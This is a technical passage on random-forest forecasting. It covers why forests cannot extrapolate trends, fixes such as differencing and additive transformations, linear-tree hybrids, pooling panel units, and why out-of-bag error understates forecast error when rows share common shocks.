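A linear regression forecast is also a weighted sum of past outcomes, but its weights can be negative. Regressing each value on lag 1 by least squares, using the same seven rows, gives weights of −2/7, −1/7, 0, 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 and 4/7 from the oldest row to the newest. They sum to one and give a forecast of 11. The negative weights on the oldest, lowest outcomes push the forecast above the highest outcome.

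Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a real panel of corn yields in 99 Iowa counties. For 2015, a forest trained on earlier years had an RMSE just over 10% higher than a linear regression's. Better seeds and farming methods had been raising yields for decades, and the forest could not forecast a yield higher than any in its training data. In some years the weather was also hotter and drier than anything in the training data. A forest makes the same prediction for such a year as it would for the most extreme weather it was trained on, whereas a regression extends its fitted line beyond the data.

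### Removing the trend before training

The simplest remedy is differencing, which means training on period-to-period changes, as ARIMA models usually do. In the series from 1 to 10, every change is 1, so the forest forecasts a change of 1 and the forecaster adds it to the last value to get 11. Differencing loses one observation, leaving six rows instead of seven. Some series still have a trend after one round of differencing and need a second.

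Martínez and Frías prefer what they call the additive transformation:

1. Average the lags in each row.
2. Subtract that average from the row's outcome and, optionally, from each of its lags.
3. Train the forest on the transformed rows.
4. To forecast, transform the new row's lags in the same way, run the forest, and add the average of the original lags to its prediction.

In the row with lags 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the lags' average of 2 changes the outcome from 4 to 2 and the lags to −1, 0 and 1. All seven rows become identical. The latest lags (8, 9 and 10) average 9, so the forecast is 9 + 2 = 11, and the next is 10 + 2 = 12. Transforming the lags as well as the outcome lets the forest compare recent patterns instead of levels, so a dip in sales from 50 to 45 can resemble an earlier dip from 30 to 25.

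The multiplicative transformation divides by the average of the lags instead of subtracting it. It suits a series that grows by a steady percentage, because the ratio of each value to the average of its lags is then constant. On the series from 1 to 10, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, and the forest cannot predict a ratio below 1.25. Fully grown trees would forecast 11.4, 12.9, 14.5 and 16.4, so the error grows with the horizon.

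Economists usually forecast growth rates. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, used the average growth rate or average change over the whole horizon as the outcome. With logarithms, the growth version is

$$g_{t,h} = \frac{\ln Y_{t+h} - \ln Y_t}{h}$$

where Y is the original series and h the horizon. If a retail chain sells 50 million this quarter and the forest forecasts average growth of 0.02 over the next four quarters, the sales forecast is 50 × e^0.08, or 54.2 million. This approach works with direct forecasts.

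With any of these transformations, a forest still cannot predict values outside the range of its training targets, but the transformed quantity is less likely to leave that range. For example, a forest trained on growth rates can forecast record sales, but it cannot forecast a growth rate higher than any it was trained on.

The choice of transformation also affects noise. If sales vary independently around a fixed level with variance σ², the change from one quarter to the next has variance 2σ², because it combines the noise in two observations. The difference between a quarter's sales and the average of the previous four quarters has variance 1.25σ². Subtracting an average of several lags is therefore safer when a trend is uncertain and single observations are noisy.

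### Annual and quarterly series from the M4 competition

Martínez and Frías compared the transformations on the 23,000 annual M4 series. In about 76% of the series, test values went outside the historical range. The table shows the mean and median MASE across all series for a single tree with five lags.

| Transformation | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| Additive, outcome and lags | 3.39 | 2.47 |
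| Additive, outcome only | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Differencing | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Multiplicative, outcome and lags | 4.56 | 3.30 |
| Multiplicative, outcome only | 4.65 | 3.29 |

The additive transformation cut the mean error by 57%. Differencing nearly matched it on median error but did much worse on mean error, so it must have failed badly on some series. The comparison is not quite even, because Martínez and Frías applied the other transformations to every series but differenced a series only when a statistical test indicated that it was needed.

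The forest's M4 scores given earlier used the additive transformation to adjust for trend. The table below adds bagging and the medians. The quarterly forecasts used four lags and a horizon of eight quarters.

| Method | Annual, mean | Annual, median | Quarterly, mean | Quarterly, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.17 | 2.28 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Bagging | 3.35 | 2.41 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| ARIMA | 3.40 | 2.31 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
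| Exponential smoothing | 3.44 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

On annual data, the forest's mean error was 7% to 8% lower than that of the classical methods, but its median error was only about 2% lower. Much of its advantage therefore came from series on which the classical methods had very large errors. On quarterly data, the forest had higher mean and median errors than the classical methods.

The annual result probably overstates the forest's accuracy a little. Martínez and Frías compared the six versions of the tree on the same test years they later used to compare the forest with ARIMA, so they already knew which transformation worked best in those years. The quarterly series are a better check on that choice. The forest's lead over bagging is also hard to interpret because the forest had 500 trees and bagging had 25.

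The transformation mattered far more than the choice between a forest and a classical method. Without it, a single tree's mean error on annual data was more than double that of any method in the second table. If a forest does badly on growing series, the first thing to check is whether it was trained on raw levels.

### Why straight lines are expensive for trees

Growth may still be persistent after the trend is removed, with each quarter's growth a steady fraction of the previous quarter's. A tree has to approximate this linear relationship with steps, and each step is an average that needs its own training rows.

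Suppose that the outcome rises in a straight line with a single, evenly spread predictor, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. A tree that divides the predictor into K equal groups misses a share 1/K² of the signal, because it treats each group as flat. Estimating K averages from n rows adds an error of about K/n times the noise variance. In units of the noise variance, the total is

$$\frac{1}{K^2} + \frac{K}{n}$$

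With 240 rows, the tree's error is lowest with eight groups, at 0.049. Least squares estimates two parameters and has an error of about 2/240, or 0.008. Both errors are small compared with the noise variance of 1, so with one predictor the tree's forecasts are only slightly worse than those from least squares.

The difference is much larger with several predictors. If four unrelated predictors contribute equally and the tree divides each into K groups, it needs K⁴ final groups. Three groups per predictor would mean 81 final groups with about three rows in each. The best choice is two groups per predictor, which gives an error of 0.32, compared with about 0.02 for least squares. Averaging many trees removes part of this error because their steps fall in different places. Lags that move together also make the problem easier. Still, in the simulations on linear data described earlier, a forest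 with 1,000 rows did worse than least squares with 250.

In *Local Linear Forests*, Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018) simulated 600 rows with five predictors, two with linear effects and three with nonlinear effects. The forest's trees split most often on the predictor with the strongest linear effect, particularly near the top, which left fewer rows for finding the nonlinear effects. In another simulation, they kept one curved relationship and added up to 19 linear ones, and the forest's error rose steeply.

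### Fitting a forest to what a regression misses

The simplest hybrid fits an autoregression, trains a forest on its errors, and adds the two predictions. The forest then has to model only what the autoregression missed. This assumes that the relationship is roughly the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) reports that the hybrid typically outperforms a plain forest for such relationships.

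For the first step, Zhang and colleagues use a lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero. They choose the penalty by testing the whole hybrid, not the lasso alone. A very large penalty removes the linear part and leaves an ordinary forest, so this procedure can drop the linear step if the forest does better without it.

Simulations compared a hybrid of the lasso and a random forest with each method alone on three relationships, with test rows either inside or mostly outside the range of the training data. With 1,000 training rows, the hybrid had a lower RMSE than the forest in all six cases, and the margin was wide outside the training range. The lasso alone was slightly better than the hybrid when the relationship was purely linear. The hybrid also predicted Iowa corn yields better than the forest did. It usually worked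 best with a larger penalty than the lasso would have used alone, which leaves more of the signal to the forest.

In *LGB+* (2026), Goulet Coulombe criticises the usual two-step version because the regression is fitted first, at full strength, and absorbs as much of the signal as possible. If the regression fits a temporary pattern as though it were stable, the forest has to correct the error with limited data. In his earlier tests on US data, a forest fitted to an autoregression's errors gave much more volatile results than a method that let the autoregression change over time.

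### Fitting a line around each forecast

Local linear forests keep the forest's weights but replace the weighted average with a weighted regression. For a new row x₀, Friedberg and colleagues choose a level μ and a set of slopes θ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x_0)\,\bigl(y_i - \mu - (x_i - x_0)\theta\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The forecast is μ, the height of the fitted line at x₀. The last term is a ridge penalty on the slopes.

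In the series from 1 to 10, the forest's weights give an average outcome of 9.54 and an average lag 1 of 8.54, but the new row's lag 1 is 10. A regression on lag 1 with no penalty has a slope of 1, which corrects the forecast to 9.54 + (10 − 8.54) = 11. With a penalty, the forecast would be between 9.54 and 11.

Friedberg and colleagues also change how the trees split. Before each split, the method fits a ridge regression to the rows in the group, then chooses the cut that best separates the regression's errors. The trees then rarely split on predictors with a strong linear effect, because the final regression captures those effects.

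With 500 training rows and 20 predictors, the method reduced RMSE from 8.82 to 4.85 on a standard test function with both linear and curved parts. With five predictors, RMSE fell from 2.36 to 2.03. The method did worse than a plain forest in one case, a smooth function with five predictors and 10,000 rows. On the standard function, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 59% to 75% of the time, compared with 45% to 70% for a plain forest.

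The theory behind local linear forests assumes independent rows, a smooth relationship and "honest" trees, which use one set of rows to choose splits and another to calculate predictions. In a short panel, honesty leaves few rows for each task. If each tree samples 120 of 240 rows and divides them equally, it has only 60 for choosing splits and 60 for calculating predictions.

### Letting the coefficients vary

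Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, puts the linear model inside the trees. The Macroeconomic Random Forest has two equations:

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

X_t is a short list of predictors, such as a constant and two lags, and β_t holds their coefficients in period t. The forest F predicts these coefficients from a longer list, S_t, which can include dozens of economic indicators and the date. An ordinary forest is the special case in which X_t contains only a constant.

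For retail sales, a tree might split on unemployment, with next quarter's growth 0.8 times this quarter's when unemployment is below 6% and 0.3 times when it is above. The algorithm fits a separate ridge regression on each side of every candidate split and keeps the split with the lowest total error. The regressions also include neighbouring periods at reduced weight, which stops the coefficients from changing abruptly between periods. In a stacked panel, those neighbours would have to come from the same unit.

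Goulet Coulombe tested the new method on simulated series with 110 or 260 training observations. When the data came from an ordinary autoregression with two lags, the plain forest did badly at both lengths. With 110 observations, the new method's RMSE was typically within 10% of that of a forecast using the true coefficients, though an ordinary autoregression did better. When the series switched between regimes and then settled into a simple autoregression, the new method was best or joint best at every horizon with 110 observations.

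The method assumes that the forecaster has chosen a good, short X_t. When Goulet Coulombe replaced the two lags with random noise, the method lost its advantage but still performed about as well as a plain forest. He warns that a bad choice could do more harm when the constant changes in complicated ways. Each final group also needs enough observations to fit a regression rather than take an average, so the trees cannot grow as deep as those in a plain forest.

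### Boosting with trees and lines

LGB+ is a form of gradient boosting that avoids choosing the linear predictors in advance. At every step, it separately fits a small tree and a linear regression to the remaining errors, with the regression using only the predictor most correlated with those errors. It tests both on rows left out of that step's training sample and adds a fraction of the better one to the model.

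A simpler version adds a block of trees and then one linear step on a fixed schedule. Goulet Coulombe suggests 5 to 20 trees per block. With about 250 rows, the left-out sets are small, so the wrong candidate can win by chance, which may be why the fixed schedule did best in more of his simulated settings. Both versions rely on small steps and a sensible stopping point to prevent overfitting. When the true relationship was linear, LGB+ trailed least squares by less than any other nonlinear method he tested, and when it was highly nonlinear, LGB+ did about as well as methods based only on trees.

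Trees can also supply the parameters of an existing forecasting model, as in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024). The forecasts can then fall outside the range of past outcomes, even though the parameters stay within the range the trees learned.

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović point out that the range limit also stops a forest from forecasting absurd values, and adding a linear part brings back that risk. In their UK data, some versions of the Macroeconomic Random Forest gave better forecasts of the pandemic's unprecedented fall in hours worked because they could extrapolate. In *LGB+*, however, the linear part made forecasts of US industrial production worse after the pandemic, when indicators that had preceded earlier recessions pointed to a recession that never came. With 20 quarters of retail data, a forecaster has little evidence about which of these cases the next shock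 will resemble. A cautious start is to use growth rates and fit a forest to the errors of a heavily penalised regression, because the penalty limits how far the linear part can move a forecast.

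## Pooling countries, firms or products in one forest

A forecaster with the retail panel can grow a separate forest for each chain, on 20 rows, or one forest on all 240. A bootstrap sample of 20 rows contains only about 13 different rows, so a tree with four different rows in each final group has about three groups. A bootstrap sample of the whole panel contains about 152 different rows, enough for about 38 such groups. But pooling makes each chain's forecast depend partly on the other chains' outcomes, which bias the forecast if the chains respond differently to the same conditions.

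### Less variance, more bias

The simplest forecast is an average. Suppose that quarterly growth has a noise variance of σ² at every chain, that the noise is independent across rows, and that the chains' true average growth rates differ with variance τ². A chain's own average over T quarters has an expected squared error of σ²/T. The average over all N chains has an expected squared error of

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{NT}$$

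The first part is squared bias and the second is variance. The pooled average is more accurate when τ² is below σ²/T. With 20 quarters of data and noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, pooling is more accurate when the standard deviation of the chains' true averages is below 0.45 points.

In *Forecasting with panel data*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) derive a similar result for linear regressions. Estimating a separate regression for each unit adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of time periods. Pooling adds an error that depends on how much the coefficients differ between units, and this error remains however long the panel becomes. Separate regressions therefore forecast better once the panel is long enough. They are least reliable when the predictors are far from their usual values, as in a recession.

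A pooled forest can adapt to differences between series that a pooled regression would average away. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) shows that one model for all series can produce the same forecasts as separate models, even if the series are dissimilar. For example, if sales swing widely at a fashion chain and barely move at a grocer, their lags differ, so a tree can put them in different groups. Four lags cannot separate two chains that have had the same recent sales but have different prospects. More lags may separate them, and a pooled model can use more lags than a separate one because it has more rows to train on. Going from four lags to eight would still leave 192 rows in the retail panel.

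### What common shocks cost

The variance formula above treats all 240 rows as independent. If m chains share each quarter and any two of their outcomes have correlation r, the variance of the average of n rows is

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\,r\bigr)$$

The effective number of rows is the number of independent rows that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

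With 12 chains and a correlation of 0.5, this is 240/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 37.

| Correlation within a quarter | Effective rows, 12 chains | Effective rows, 100 chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 114 | 183 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding 88 chains to the panel is worth about three independent rows. More quarters would help much more.

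The formula assumes that every quarter has the same number of rows, all outcomes have the same variance, every pair of chains has the same correlation, and different quarters are independent. The last assumption is usually false for sales. If the correlation between two sales figures also halved with each quarter separating them, both within and between chains, the effective number would fall from 37 to about 13.

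The formula also applies only to estimating an average, so 37 is not the sample size of a forest. National unemployment has one value per quarter, so the panel contains at most 20 values of it, however many chains there are. A predictor that differs between chains in the same quarter, such as a price cut at some of them, is easier to study. A shock that hits all the chains equally cancels out when the forecaster compares them, so the comparison is more precise than it would be with independent rows.

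Common shocks weaken the case for pooling because they raise the variance of the pooled average but not of a chain's own average. The pooled average is then more accurate only if τ² is below (1 − r)σ²/T. With a correlation of 0.5, this lowers the limit on the standard deviation of the chains' true averages from 0.45 points to 0.32.

Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, find that pooling a linear regression divides the variance of its forecasts by roughly the number of units. This result requires the dependence between units to fade quickly with distance. A national recession can break this condition because it affects firms across the country. Their exact formula for the pooled variance includes the covariance between every pair of units, so it accounts for the smaller benefit of pooling when units are correlated. Pesaran and colleagues assume independent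 units for their pooled results.

### Telling the units apart

Adding the chain's name as a predictor lets a forest treat chains differently. The main risk is that it gives the algorithm many ways to fit noise. Twelve names can be divided into two groups in 2,047 ways, and the algorithm chooses among them using the same outcomes it is trained to predict. Numbering the chains from 1 to 12 reduces the possible splits to 11 but imposes an arbitrary order.

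Another option is a yes-or-no column for each chain. With four lags and 12 such columns, randomForest's default mtry is 5, so about 18% of splits have no lag among their five candidate columns. Once a tree isolates a chain, at most 20 different rows remain for the splits below, as in a separate forest for that chain.

Unit names also fail as predictors for new units. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (2017) shows that careless handling of categories absent from the training data can systematically bias a forest. If a chain joins the panel later, the forest has to send it down one side of every split on names, with no training data on which side is right.

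Subtracting each chain's average removes differences in level without using the chains' names. For the outcome in quarter 12, the forecaster averages that chain's growth in quarters 1 to 11, subtracts that average from the outcome and the lags, and adds it back to the forecast. An average over all quarters would include quarter 12 and later ones, which a real forecaster could not have known.

Short histories make these averages noisy. If growth varies independently around a fixed level, subtracting a four-quarter average raises the noise variance by 25%, compared with about 5% for a 19-quarter average. Pick and Timmermann (2024) point out in *Panel Data Forecasting* that estimating each unit's level separately does not benefit from the other units' data. The additive transformation already subtracts the average of the chain's own latest lags, so a forecaster who uses it may not need a second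 adjustment.

Chain size also affects the splits. If one chain is ten times as large as another and its sales vary in proportion, its squared errors are 100 times as large, and most of the forest's splits will be ones that reduce that chain's errors. Forecasting growth rates instead of sales levels solves most of this problem. If growth is also much more erratic at some chains, the forecaster can divide by each chain's past standard deviation, although an estimate from eight independent quarters is typically off by about 25%.

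Economists often add unit averages as predictors instead of subtracting them. Yair Mundlak showed in 1978 that the two approaches give the same coefficients in a linear regression. This equivalence generally fails in nonlinear models. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026), which is about estimating causal effects rather than forecasting, warns that adjusting flexibly for unit and period averages together can remove the variation a researcher wants to study.

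A forest can use a unit's average on a predictor to identify the unit, much as it would use the unit's name. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022) used forests to predict life satisfaction in British and German household panels. It split each predictor into a person's average over the years and that year's deviation from it. Almost all of the most important predictors were averages. The forest's R² was 0.143 in Britain and 0.15 in Germany, compared with 0.140 and 0.12 for least squares.

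Characteristics that hardly change, such as a chain's floor area or home region, can also identify units. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, warn that a model can use such variables to identify units from its training data, which can cause leakage in tests meant to measure accuracy on new units. Identifying a chain is harmless when the goal is to forecast the same 12 chains. But with only 12 floor areas in the data, the forest cannot separate the effect of floor space from the chains' other differences, so there is little reason to trust its forecasts for a thirteenth chain.

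### Mixed-effects forests

A mixed-effects forest estimates one shared relationship and a separate level for each unit. Hajjem and colleagues proposed it in 2014. In its simplest form, the model for unit i in period t is

$$y_{it} = f(x_{it}) + b_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where f is the forest, b_i is the unit's effect and ε is noise. The unit effects have variance σ_b² and the noise has variance σ². Capitaine, Genuer and Thiébaut (2019), in *Random forests for high-dimensional longitudinal data*, describe the estimation, which alternates between the forest and the unit effects:

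1. Set every unit effect to zero and both variances to 1.
2. Subtract each chain's current effect from its outcomes, and grow an ordinary forest on all 240 rows.
3. For each chain, average the original outcomes minus the forest's predictions. Shrink this average, ē_i, towards zero to get the new unit effect, where n_i is the chain's number of rows:

$$\hat b_i = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma^2/n_i}\;\bar e_i$$

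4. Re-estimate σ_b² from the unit effects and σ² from the remaining errors, with an allowance in each case for the uncertainty of the unit effects.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results stop changing.

Suppose σ² is 4, σ_b² is 1, and a chain's growth averages 1.2 points above the forest's predictions. With 20 rows, the shrinkage factor is 0.83 and the chain's effect is 1.0. With five rows, the factor is 0.56 and the effect is 0.67. A chain with a short history therefore stays closer to the shared forecast, and a new chain starts with an effect of zero. In step 3, the errors should come from out-of-bag predictions, because training errors are too small.

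The method has a weakness when the predictors include lags of the outcome. A chain with persistently high growth also has high lagged growth, so the forest can absorb much of the chain's effect before step 3. Random-effects models usually assume that unit effects are unrelated to the predictors, and lagged outcomes violate this assumption. The model also treats the units as independent, so it does not account for common shocks.

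In *Gaussian Process Boosting* (2020), Sigrist argues that the algorithm lacks a proper expectation step, although its developers presented it as a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for models with unobserved quantities. He also argues that nobody has shown what it converges to, and in his experiments it did not converge. His alternative combines unit effects with boosting. In *A Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Data with High-Cardinality Categorical Variables* (2023), versions of boosting and neural networks with unit effects predicted better than those without.

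Other methods change how the forest averages rows within each final group. Capitaine and colleagues re-estimate the group values to allow for correlation between rows from the same unit. Young and Bühlmann (2025), in *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference*, show that a mixed-effects forest may not reduce variance if it assumes the wrong pattern of correlation. They instead choose the weights to minimise prediction error. Suppose a final group consists of all the rows from two chains, ten from the first and one from the second, and rows from the same chain have correlation 0.5. An ordinary average gives the first chain 91% of the weight, and weighting for correlation reduces that to about 65%.

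This method needs many units. For each batch of trees, it draws half the units and divides them into separate groups for choosing splits, estimating weights and calculating predictions. With 12 chains, it draws six for each batch, so an equal division leaves two for each task.

### Evidence from linear models

Pesaran and colleagues simulated panels of 100 units and compared several ways of estimating a regression with three coefficients. One was empirical Bayes, which pulls each unit's coefficients towards the average, more strongly when the units appear similar or that unit's estimates are noisy. Step 3 of the mixed-effects forest pulls only the units' levels towards the average in this way. The table shows mean squared error relative to separate regressions for each unit, for forecasts made when the predictors were one standard deviation from their means.

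| How units differ | Pooled, 20 periods | Pooled, 50 periods | Pooled, 100 periods | Empirical Bayes, 20 periods | Empirical Bayes, 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Levels and slopes, moderately | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Levels and slopes, strongly | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With 20 periods, pooling helped unless the units differed strongly, but with 50 it no longer helped in any of these cases. Forests need more data than a regression with three coefficients, so pooling probably continues to help forests at higher numbers of periods, though these simulations did not test that.

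Pesaran and colleagues also forecast house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and 187 components of the consumer price index, with 60 periods in each training window. For house prices, pooling reduced the average mean squared error by 8% and beat separate regressions in 61% of areas. For consumer prices, the average reduction was 12%, but pooling was more accurate for only 44% of the series, so the average gain came from a minority of series with large improvements. Empirical Bayes reduced the average error by 10% for house prices and 11% for consumer prices, and beat separate regressions for 94% of areas and 98% of consumer price series.

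Letting only some coefficients differ can also work. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) used penalised regressions to estimate euro-area growth before the official figures came out. A panel model that gave each country its own coefficients on lagged growth generally did better than one that pooled every coefficient, but before the pandemic both did worse than a model of the euro area as a whole.

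### Evidence from forests

Bolhuis and Rayner (2020), in *The More the Merrier?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, asked which countries to pool in a random forest. They estimated current quarterly output growth for nine countries, using data on up to 102 countries from 1987 to 2018. Their method has two steps:

1. Train a forest on each country separately and test how well it predicts growth in the target country. Rank the countries by accuracy.
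2. Add countries to the target's data in that order, train a forest on each pool, and keep the pool with the lowest out-of-sample error.

The ranking makes the search manageable, since 102 countries could form far too many pools to test them all. It reflects data quality as well as economic similarity. Turkey's closest matches included Mexico and Malaysia, which have large manufacturing sectors, but also Japan and Finland, which had good data.

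For most of the nine countries, the error fell as the first countries were added to the pool, then rose as less similar ones were added. The best pool had about 20 countries for Turkey, between 20 and 60 for six others, and 5 to 10 for Lithuania. Forests trained on the best pools generally had errors 10% to 20% lower than forests trained on one country or on the full panel. For Austria and Germany, pooling too many countries was worse than using domestic data alone. Forecasts for Iceland, which is unusually dependent on fish and aluminium exports, were best with no other country in the pool.

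These gains are probably overstated, because Bolhuis and Rayner report them for the pool size with the lowest error in the test years. A retailer with 12 chains would have only 12 pool sizes to compare, but it would have only 20 quarters of data for comparing them. Using a few groups chosen in advance, such as grocers and fashion chains, would reduce the effect of chance.

*Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) also argues for grouping series by how well the same model predicts them. It notes that pooled models had beaten separate ones on several datasets, but those comparisons do not show that pooling also improves forests trained on 240 rows. Pick and Timmermann are cautious about machine learning on panels with few units and short histories, where they expect estimation error to dominate.

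Forecasters can also hedge by averaging a pooled forecast with one from the unit's own data. Pesaran and colleagues found that equal weights worked quite well in both of their applications. A retail chain could give equal weight to the pooled forest's forecast and one from exponential smoothing on its own sales, which avoids estimating the weights from 20 quarters.

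## Out-of-bag error when rows are related

A forecaster with only 20 quarters of outcomes can hardly spare any of them for testing. Out-of-bag (OOB) error, which Breiman proposed in 1996, needs no separate test set. It tests a forest on each training row using only the trees grown without that row. It works well when rows are independent, but in a panel it usually understates the forest's forecast error.

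### How the calculation works

1. For each row, find the trees whose bootstrap samples do not contain it.
2. Average those trees' predictions for the row. This is its OOB prediction.
3. Subtract the OOB prediction from the actual outcome and square the difference.
4. Average the squared differences over all rows.

In symbols, with O_i for the set of trees that grew without row i and |O_i| for their number:

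$$\hat y_i^{\,\text{OOB}} = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{b \in O_i} T_b(x_i), \qquad \text{OOB error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - \hat y_i^{\,\text{OOB}}\bigr)^2$$

In the retail panel, each tree leaves out about 88 of the 240 rows. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 leave out any given row and can be used for its out-of-bag prediction.

*Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (Samyak, Bates and colleagues, 2022) notes that with many trees, OOB error is almost the same as the error from leave-one-out cross-validation. That method removes one row at a time, trains on the rest and predicts the missing row. It would need 240 forests for the retail panel, while OOB error needs one.

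To see when the estimate is fair, write each outcome as a predictable part m(x) plus noise ε with variance σ². The expected squared OOB error of a row is then

$$\sigma^2 + E\bigl[(m(x_i) - \hat y_i^{\,\text{OOB}})^2\bigr] - 2\,\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_i,\, \hat y_i^{\,\text{OOB}})$$

The first two terms are the noise and the forest's error, which also affect forecasts of new rows. The covariance should be zero, and Ramosaj and Pauly (2018) point out in *Consistent Estimation of Residual Variance with Random Forest Out-Of-Bag Errors* that it is zero when rows are independent, because the trees that make an OOB prediction were grown only on other rows, which contain no information about the predicted row's noise. In six simulations by Samyak and colleagues with 110 independent rows and some real signal, the average OOB error was within 2% of the true error.

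### What left-out rows share with the others

If a tree's sample leaves out one chain's sales for quarter 12, it still has an 87% chance of containing the same chain's row for quarter 11, quarter 13 or both. On average, it also contains about seven of the other 11 chains' rows for quarter 12, so the tree has almost certainly trained on data affected by any shock the chains shared in that quarter.

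Trees can easily group rows from the same quarter. For example, two splits on national unemployment can isolate a quarter. Even without such a predictor, trees can group these rows because common shocks in earlier quarters give the chains similar lagged values.

Suppose an OOB prediction gives 40% of its weight to other chains' rows from the same quarter, and the noise at any two chains in a quarter has a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between the prediction and the held-out row's noise is then 0.4 × 0.5σ², or 0.2σ², and the OOB error is too low by twice that, 0.4σ². A forest with a true forecast error of 1.2σ² would have an OOB error of 0.8σ², which is below the σ² error of a forecaster who knew the exact relationship. The forest can't use same-quarter rows when it forecasts next quarter, because no chain has reported that quarter's sales yet.

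Leakage from later quarters also affects OOB error. On average, just over half of the rows available for predicting a left-out row come from the same quarter or a later one. Because sales are persistent, the figures for quarter 13 help predict quarter 12, but a real forecaster would not have had them. OOB error therefore measures how well a forest fills gaps in a mostly known history, which is easier than forecasting.

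Applied work does not always make this distinction. *GDP-GFCF Dynamics Across Global Economies* (2025), which compares forests with panel regressions on country data, describes OOB error as an unbiased estimate that makes a separate test set unnecessary. That is reasonable for independent rows but not for a panel of countries that share recessions.

### Overlapping outcomes

Longer horizons make the problem worse when the outcome is an average over several periods. If quarterly growth is independent over time, the correlation between average growth over h quarters and the same average starting k quarters later is

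$$1 - \frac{k}{h} \quad \text{for } k < h$$

With a horizon of four quarters, neighbouring outcomes share three of their four quarters of growth and have a correlation of 0.75. A row in the middle of a chain's history has six neighbours whose outcomes overlap its own. In the 204-row version of the retail panel, a bootstrap sample that leaves out this row contains at least one of those six about 99.8% of the time.

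Neighbouring rows also tend to have similar lags, so trees often put them in the same group. The forest can then predict much of a left-out outcome from its neighbours even if growth is completely unpredictable. A forecaster who compares OOB errors across horizons could wrongly conclude that annual growth is easier to forecast than quarterly growth.

### The opposite bias in small classification samples

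OOB error can also be too high. In *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, Janitza and Hornung (2018) studied forests that assign rows to classes, such as tumour or healthy tissue. With 20 rows split equally between two classes and 1,000 useless predictors, the OOB error rate was 10 to 30 percentage points too high, depending on mtry. The bias was smaller with 100 rows and almost disappeared with 1,000. On six genetic data sets, with 20 or 30 training rows each, the bias was about 5 points.

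The bias in out-of-bag error was largest with equal class sizes, few rows, many predictors, weak effects and little correlation between predictors. Suppose there are ten rows from each class. Leaving out a row from class A leaves nine from A and ten from B, so trees grown without it lean slightly towards B, the wrong class for that row. Because the trees vote, a slight lean can change the result. Ten-fold cross-validation had the same bias. Giving every tree the same class proportions as the full data removed most of it.

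These figures do not apply to sales or growth forecasts. Regression trees average outcomes instead of voting, so leaving out one row has a much smaller effect. If outcomes are pure noise with variance σ² and the forecast is the average of n rows, the leave-one-out error is σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)) and the true error is σ²(1 + 1/n). With 20 rows, leave-one-out overestimates the true error by only about 0.25%, and common shocks are a much bigger concern in a panel.

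### How precise the estimate is

The simplest standard error for OOB error treats the squared errors of different rows as independent. These errors are related even when the rows are independent, because every row helps to train trees that predict other rows. Samyak and colleagues tested this standard error in nine regression settings with 110 rows, and 90% confidence intervals based on it missed the true error 11.6% to 16.4% of the time instead of 10%.

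Samyak and colleagues proposed two better standard errors, based on how the OOB error changes when one row gets slightly more weight or drops out. Intervals from the second method missed the true error 6.6% to 9.9% of the time. Both methods reuse the existing trees, but they need more trees than the OOB error does to be stable, and the simulations used 3,000.

Common shocks widen the intervals further. If errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 within a quarter, their squares have a correlation of 0.25. For the retail panel, the correct standard error is then about 1.9 times the simple one, so a 90% interval of ±15% becomes ±29%. A forecaster can allow for this by averaging the squared errors within each quarter and calculating the standard error from the 20 averages. This corrects the interval's width but not the bias, so the interval may still be centred on an error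 estimate that is much too low.

In classification simulations, Krupkin and Hardin (2023, *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*) found that OOB error was closer on average to the error of the forest actually grown than to the average error of forests grown from samples of the same size. Earlier work on linear and logistic regression had found that cross-validation was closer to the average error across models fitted to different samples. The simulation result supports using OOB error when a retailer will rely on one forest, but the simulations had independent rows and uncorrelated predictors.

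Out-of-bag error may also be imprecise because bootstrap samples contain different numbers of distinct rows. For the retail panel, the number is typically within about five of 152. Peng (2025), in *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, held this number constant by drawing rows until each sample contained 63.2% of the rows in the data set. Peng repeated Breiman's original experiments with bagged trees on 12 data sets, using 100 random seeds and 50 repetitions per seed.

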